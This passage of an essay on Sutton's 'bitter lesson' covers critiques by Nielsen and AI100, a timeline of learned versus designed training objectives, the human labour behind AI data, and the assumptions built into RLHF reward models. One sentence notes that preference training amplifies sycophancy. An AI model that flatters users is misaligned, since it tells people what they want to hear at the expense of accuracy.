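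The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen objects that the word "ultimately" gives no guidance about timing. Deep Blue combined a search of about 200 million positions a second with thousands of features based on expert knowledge. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

A rough calculation supports the guess. At Chung's rate, a given sum bought 10,000 times as much computing in 2017 as in 1997. AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours, which would have taken about ten years on equally expensive machines in 1997.

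Nielsen also points to problems outside Sutton's list. Nobody builds a pocket calculator by training a network, and in factoring large numbers, better algorithms have contributed more than faster computers. In some areas of physics, researchers make learning practical by building in known symmetries. Nielsen concludes that the bitter lesson is only a useful heuristic.

AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, reached a similar view in 2021. Its *Does it appear "building in how we think" works* describes a swing back and forth between general and specialised methods. In the 1960s and 1970s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to build general problem-solving methods. Expert systems, with their specialised knowledge, beat these in the 1980s, and deep learning brought general methods back in the 2010s. The study's panel thought limits on data, energy and computing might soon end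 deep learning's dominance, but ChatGPT appeared 14 months later, and the strongest systems of 2026 are still deep networks. The panel's case for hybrids has held up better. One of its examples was Dr. Fill, which won a 2021 crossword tournament by combining deep learning with older search methods and knowledge of crosswords.

### Are language models an example of the bitter lesson?

Sutton thinks language models support the essay because they use enormous amounts of computing, but contradict it because they learn from text that people wrote. In the interview with Patel, he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of an approach based on human knowledge falling behind. He also denies that next-token prediction is a real goal, because predicting a text does not change it. Next-token prediction is a training objective, but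 Sutton wants a goal that an agent can use to judge which actions are better.

Patel suggested that a language model could be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle but has always turned out badly in practice. AlphaZero supports his claim about practice, since it surpassed AlphaGo without human games. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is so far evidence against that claim, because it started from human text and then improved greatly through reinforcement learning. Sutton regards mathematics as a special case that resembles planning, because a system can work out the consequences of its steps without observing the world.

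Developers also train on synthetic data produced by programs or other models. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed, who founded the new laboratory with Sutton, asks who would generate this data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on holiday. Someone has to decide which data is good, so human expertise still limits what the system can learn. Brooks makes a similar complaint, but he wants the human contribution to be counted, while Javed wants systems to learn without it.

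Sutton himself no longer relies much on the lesson as a forecast. He told Patel that it was an observation about one 70-year period and need not apply to the next 70 years.

### Checking the order of events

The dates don't closely match a history that runs from expert systems to supervised deep learning to learned rewards.

| Year | Development | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Samuel's checkers program learns to score positions | Designed |
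| 1960 | Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff's circuit adjusts its weights to reduce squared error | Designed |
| 1972 | Work on MYCIN begins | No training objective |
| 1980 | Digital uses XCON to configure computers | No training objective |
| 1991 | TD-Gammon learns backgammon | Designed |
| 2000 | Ng and Russell publish methods for inverse reinforcement learning | Learned |
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet challenge | Designed |
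| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues learn rewards from comparisons | Learned |
| 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, trained largely on written checks | Mostly designed |

Programs that learned by reducing a hand-written loss existed more than a decade before MYCIN. Reinforcement learning is about as old. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the term to the 1960s and credits Harry Klopf with reviving the idea of learning by trial and error in 1972, the year work on MYCIN began. Methods for learning a reward appeared 12 years before AlexNet. The three stages describe which approach attracted the most attention and money at a given time, and are a poor guide to when each was invented.

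The sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières (2018) explain part of this as a rivalry between connectionist researchers, who built networks that learned from examples, and symbolic researchers, who programmed rules and logic. The symbolic side dominated AI for decades and often ridiculed the connectionists, who regained the lead once they had large data sets and fast processors. On this account, deep learning revived an older programme that expert systems had helped to push aside, rather than growing out of expert systems.

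The rivalry between learned and programmed methods divides researchers differently from AI100's pendulum between general and specialised ones. Simon and Newell wanted general methods, as Sutton does, but theirs manipulated symbols and mostly did not learn.

### Where the human work went

Brooks's claim that human work moved is easier to check than his claim about total cost. In the 1980s, much of that work was interviewing specialists, which was done by programmers known as knowledge engineers. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing these engineers in their laboratories. She found that they treated knowledge as something explicit that an expert could hand over, and paid little attention to what people know only through practice or from working with others. This helps explain the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, since specialists could not explain to an engineer what they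 had never put into words.

In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT course, Daniel Roy argues that Forsythe's focus on the engineers is too narrow. He says any formal way of writing down knowledge requires decisions about what exists and how to reason about it, and those decisions bias the result no matter who interviews the experts. For example, a doctor's sense that a patient looks ill is hard to express in if-then rules.

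ImageNet relied on people to sort and label its images, which took little training. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, said in a 2015 talk that almost 50,000 online workers in 167 countries had helped.

Longer instructions returned with language models, as did very low pay for some tasks. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI through a contractor and took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Their labels went into a system for detecting such text. InstructGPT's contractors were a separate group.

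By 2025 developers were also hiring specialists again. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 rubric criteria for 5,000 conversations. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying these experts more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. Demand extended to test environments, in which an agent practises a task and a check scores the result. A sponsor of Sutton's interview with Patel advertised realistic environments for reinforcement learning, backed by a large network of subject experts.

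Physicians who write rubric criteria, like the specialists who supplied MYCIN's rules, put part of their judgement into explicit statements. But MYCIN's rules specified how to reach a conclusion, while a rubric describes a good answer and the policy has to learn how to produce it.

Human work also achieves much more than it used to. MYCIN's almost 500 rules took several years to develop and covered a few kinds of infection, whereas 40 contractors were enough to change how InstructGPT answered nearly any request. This comparison overstates the contractors' contribution, because the model had already learned from text written by millions of people outside OpenAI. Brooks is right that accounts of deep learning often leave out such work. But if the same effort now produces a far more capable system, counting it doesn't refute Sutton.

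### What a learned reward inherits

Developers who use collected judgements to learn a reward also rely on old ideas about what those judgements mean. Lambert and colleagues trace one of these ideas to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing both how good or bad an outcome is and how probable. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed this way. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem behind expected utility theory, which supplies four of the five conditions under which a Markov reward can express a goal.

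The word "reward" came from psychology, where Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner studied how animals learn from the results of their actions. The mathematics for maximising it came largely from control theory, in which engineers usually know their goal, such as minimising energy use. RLHF applies these tools to conversation, where nobody can compute the best answer.

Lambert and colleagues list assumptions that came along with the tools, and reasons to doubt them:

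| Assumption | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| People have preferences that others can measure | Some economists think preferences only summarise habits, social norms and duties; others point out that people have preferences about their own preferences |
| A choice shows what someone prefers | The way a screen displays the options affects the choice |
| Preferences stay the same | They change with time and setting, and perhaps during a long session of labelling |
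| One score can represent many people | No way of combining preferences meets every reasonable standard of fairness |
| The reward model contains only its raters' preferences | It also keeps biases from the language model it started as |

The fourth assumption can fail with only three raters. Suppose the first ranks three answers in the order A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent circular preferences, so the best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same reward, although every rater had a clear favourite.

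Even without circularity, training can nearly eliminate the kind of answer a minority of raters prefers, in the same way that it amplifies sycophancy. Suppose 60% of raters prefer formal answers, 40% prefer casual ones, and the starting model writes both equally often. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy writes casual answers only about 2% of the time.

It therefore matters who the raters are. When OpenAI surveyed 19 of InstructGPT's contractors, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. They worked from OpenAI's instructions, but Lambert and colleagues ask whether professional raters follow such instructions or their own values. A comparison alone cannot show which, because a rater who dislikes an answer and a rater applying a rule against it would both mark it as worse.

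Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agree with people's choices only about 60 to 75% of the time. Some of the disagreement is noise, but some comes from people who want different things. Standard training gives a comparison of medical answers the same weight as a comparison of answers about what to cook, unless the developer weights them differently.

A 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues described reward modelling as neutral between ethical views if people gave enough feedback. The algorithm may well be neutral in this sense, since it fits whatever choices it receives. Lambert and colleagues hold the organisation using the algorithm responsible for saying whose preferences it included and how it weighed them.
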